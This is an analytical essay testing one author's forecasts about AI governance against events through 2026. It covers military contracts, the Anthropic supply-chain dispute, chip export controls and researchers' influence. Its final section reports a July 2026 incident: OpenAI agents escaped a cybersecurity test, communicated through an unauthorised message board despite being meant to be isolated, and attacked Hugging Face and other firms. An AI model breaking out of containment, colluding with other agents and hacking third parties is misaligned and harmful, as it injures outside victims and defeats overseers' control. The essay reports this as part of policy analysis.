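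The companies willing to sell to the military did come forward, but so did the famous ones. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses from its policies in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge against weapons in February 2025. By July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Elon Musk's xAI. If public visibility decided who would sell, these companies should have been among the last. One likely reason they sold is that Russia's war in Ukraine and rivalry with China made defence work more respectable. Large contracts and a government hostile to refusal also increased the incentive to sell.

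The sharpest conflict has been between the Pentagon and one of its existing suppliers, Anthropic. The company sought assurances that the government would not use its Claude models for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans, but the government refused to accept any restrictions. The Pentagon then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer describes the resulting litigation in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). In August 2026 a federal court in California found that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court voted two to one to uphold a parallel designation made under a different law. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was itself a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case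 in October, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

The rulings concern different statutes, so both can stand for now. They leave open how far a government may punish a supplier for insisting on conditions. The dispute supports Leung's broader forecast, in her conclusion, that companies would come under more pressure to serve national defence. It fits less well with her division of companies into willing and unwilling. Anthropic was willing to supply the military but objected to two uses, and the important disagreement was over who sets the terms.

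### The government will use export controls

Leung's most specific forecast was that the American government would use export controls to keep AI technology, knowledge and skilled people from adversaries, above all China. She derived this directly from her histories, in which the government had used such controls on satellites and encryption. In November 2018 the Commerce Department had asked for comments on possible controls over emerging technologies, including neural networks, speech recognition and AI chips. Leung expected such controls to work poorly on software and to provoke opposition from companies and scientists.

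Leung had worked out much of this reasoning while writing *Export Controls in the Age of AI* (2019) with Fischer and Dafoe. They argued that controls work best when a country and its allies dominate supply and when the goods are physical and hard to move. Algorithms meet neither condition, since anyone with an internet connection can send them abroad. They also warned that restricting foreign researchers could strengthen America's competitors, because more than half of the top AI talent working in the United States came from abroad. They considered export controls a niche tool, except for the equipment and expertise needed to design and make AI chips, where a few democracies still had an edge.

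That exception became American policy. According to MassPoint, a law firm, the Commerce Department did not follow its 2018 notice with matching controls on AI. CSET's *Recommendations on Export Controls for Artificial Intelligence*, published in February 2020, concluded that controlling chip-making equipment was likely to be highly effective. In October 2022 the Commerce Department restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment to make them, and it tightened the rules a year later.

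The US has since both tightened and loosened the controls. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have limited chip sales to most of the world, and the Trump administration rescinded it in May. In April 2025 Trump's officials blocked sales of Nvidia's H20, a chip designed to comply with the earlier limits, but that summer they allowed them in return for a share of the revenue. In December 2025 Trump agreed to let approved Chinese customers buy the more powerful H200 in return for 25 per cent of the revenue, but Nvidia's newest chips remained banned. Some members of Congress wanted stricter rules. By the end of April 2026 a House committee had advanced a set of export control bills, and Congress was considering a Chip Security Act that would make companies verify where their AI chips are, according to Wired-Gov's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip*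 (2026).

Leung correctly predicted the use of export controls and the resistance to them. Phenomenal World's *Knowledge Regulation and National Security in Postwar America* describes how the 2022 controls strained American chip companies that wanted to sell to China and raised tension over Taiwan, where most of the world's chips are made. The expert comment published by Wired-Gov supports her doubts about the controls' effectiveness and concludes that chip controls alone will not stop China from developing advanced AI.

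But the thesis concentrates on software, research and people, while the government has mainly targeted hardware. In her table of candidate technologies, Leung rated microprocessors low for security relevance, which helped to exclude them as a case. Studying the history of chips might have led her to focus on hardware earlier.

The loosening of chip export controls since 2025 also complicates her claim that this conflict strengthens as a technology matures. Congress kept the ban on China when it relaxed satellite controls, but the administration relaxed the chip rules for China and took a share of the proceeds.

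### Researchers will lose influence

Leung predicted that researchers would clash with companies more often but have less influence over them. She expected more clashes because companies would become more sensitive to public opinion. But she also expected companies to find it easier to do without the researchers who objected, as money, computing power and expertise accumulated inside firms. In 2019 skilled AI researchers were scarce, which gave them unusual leverage. She thought this leverage might fade as universities trained more researchers and companies turned to more directly commercial work.

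She therefore treated the protest over Project Maven as a likely anomaly. She viewed the objections to Project Dragonfly the same way. Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China that Google largely abandoned in 2018 after its privacy team objected. Protests at Amazon and Microsoft failed that year. Amazon kept selling facial recognition software to government customers after employees and civil liberties groups objected. Microsoft kept its contracts with the immigration authorities and continued to bid for the Pentagon cloud contract after Google had withdrawn.

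Almost all of these protesters were company employees, whom Leung's formal definition of researchers excludes. An employer can fire its critics, but it also loses more if they leave than a university's funder does when researchers leave.

Later events mostly support her. Google dismissed about 50 employees in April 2024 after protests against a cloud contract with the Israeli government, and it kept the contract. The main counterexample is OpenAI, where more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave after the board removed the chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. He was back within five days. This showed that AI staff still had enormous bargaining power. But they used it to restore their chief executive, and many of them had a financial stake in the company's success, so the episode is weak evidence about whether a minority could stop a profitable project on ethical grounds.

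OpenAI's dismissal of three safety researchers in October 2026 is a closer test, though the facts are disputed. *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Associated Press, 2026) gives both accounts. OpenAI said that Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni had committed a "breach of trust", and that an investigation had found they broke its policies on handling sensitive information. It denied that the dismissals were related to safety concerns or speaking out. The three rejected this and accused OpenAI of putting its own interests before safety. Korbak reported being told that the problem was the manner of communicating with METR, an outside organisation that evaluates AI systems, and replied that talking to METR was part of the job. In a letter, the three said they feared that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had discouraged open disagreement on safety.

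If the researchers' account is right, OpenAI overrode objections from people whose expertise it had needed, which is a clear case of what Leung predicted. If this was an ordinary disciplinary matter, as OpenAI says, it has little bearing on her forecast. In either case, the company was able to dismiss three safety specialists while competing for talent.

Leung also expected the state to restrict researchers through visas, export rules and reviews before publication. Some of this has happened. In May 2020 Trump barred Chinese graduate students and researchers with certain links to China's military programmes from entering the United States. But the most important limits on publication have come from companies. When OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, it withheld details of the model's size, design and training, citing both competition and safety.

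Researchers have kept more influence as advisers than as protesters. Governments commissioned an international report on AI safety led by the Canadian computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, and Britain recruited researchers, including Leung, to test advanced models within government. According to Clifford's newsletter, Leung believes that researchers' early power soon gives way to fragmentation and state dominance. Hiring researchers may be one way the state gains power.

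### Has an accident opened the third phase?

Leung's third phase usually begins with a conspicuous failure or misuse that prompts new regulation. The best candidate for such an event so far came in July 2026, when OpenAI agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot". METR investigated and found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, had communicated through an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack.

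The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer protection agency, responded by subpoenaing OpenAI and Anthropic, as CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). In November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the EU's AI Office was examining both companies after their agents had hacked other firms. Stanciuc (2026), who counts three victims besides Hugging Face, reported in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* that formal EU investigations could open in December.

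This looks much like the friction between states and companies that Leung describes, but the case is weaker because the legal powers involved predate the break-in. The EU adopted the AI Act two years earlier and had already set August 2026 as the start of enforcement. California and the Federal Trade Commission are relying on existing powers. Constantin reports that some lawyers doubt the AI Act covers what happened, because it has an exemption for research. A federal law passed in response to the break-in would be much stronger evidence for Leung's mechanism, but Congress has not passed one.

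Earlier accidents did not have this effect either. Leung lists several from 2018, including the first death caused by a self-driving car, yet she still placed AI in its second phase a year later. The release of ChatGPT in November 2022, a commercial success, probably did the most to bring AI into politics. Leung's model allows for a sudden failure as the trigger, but she pays little attention to the possibility that a technology might alarm governments by working well.

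The market also has not settled in the way her third phase requires. A few companies dominate advanced AI, but only some of them were among the seven leaders she listed. Her list included Google but not OpenAI or Anthropic, and Anthropic did not exist until 2021.
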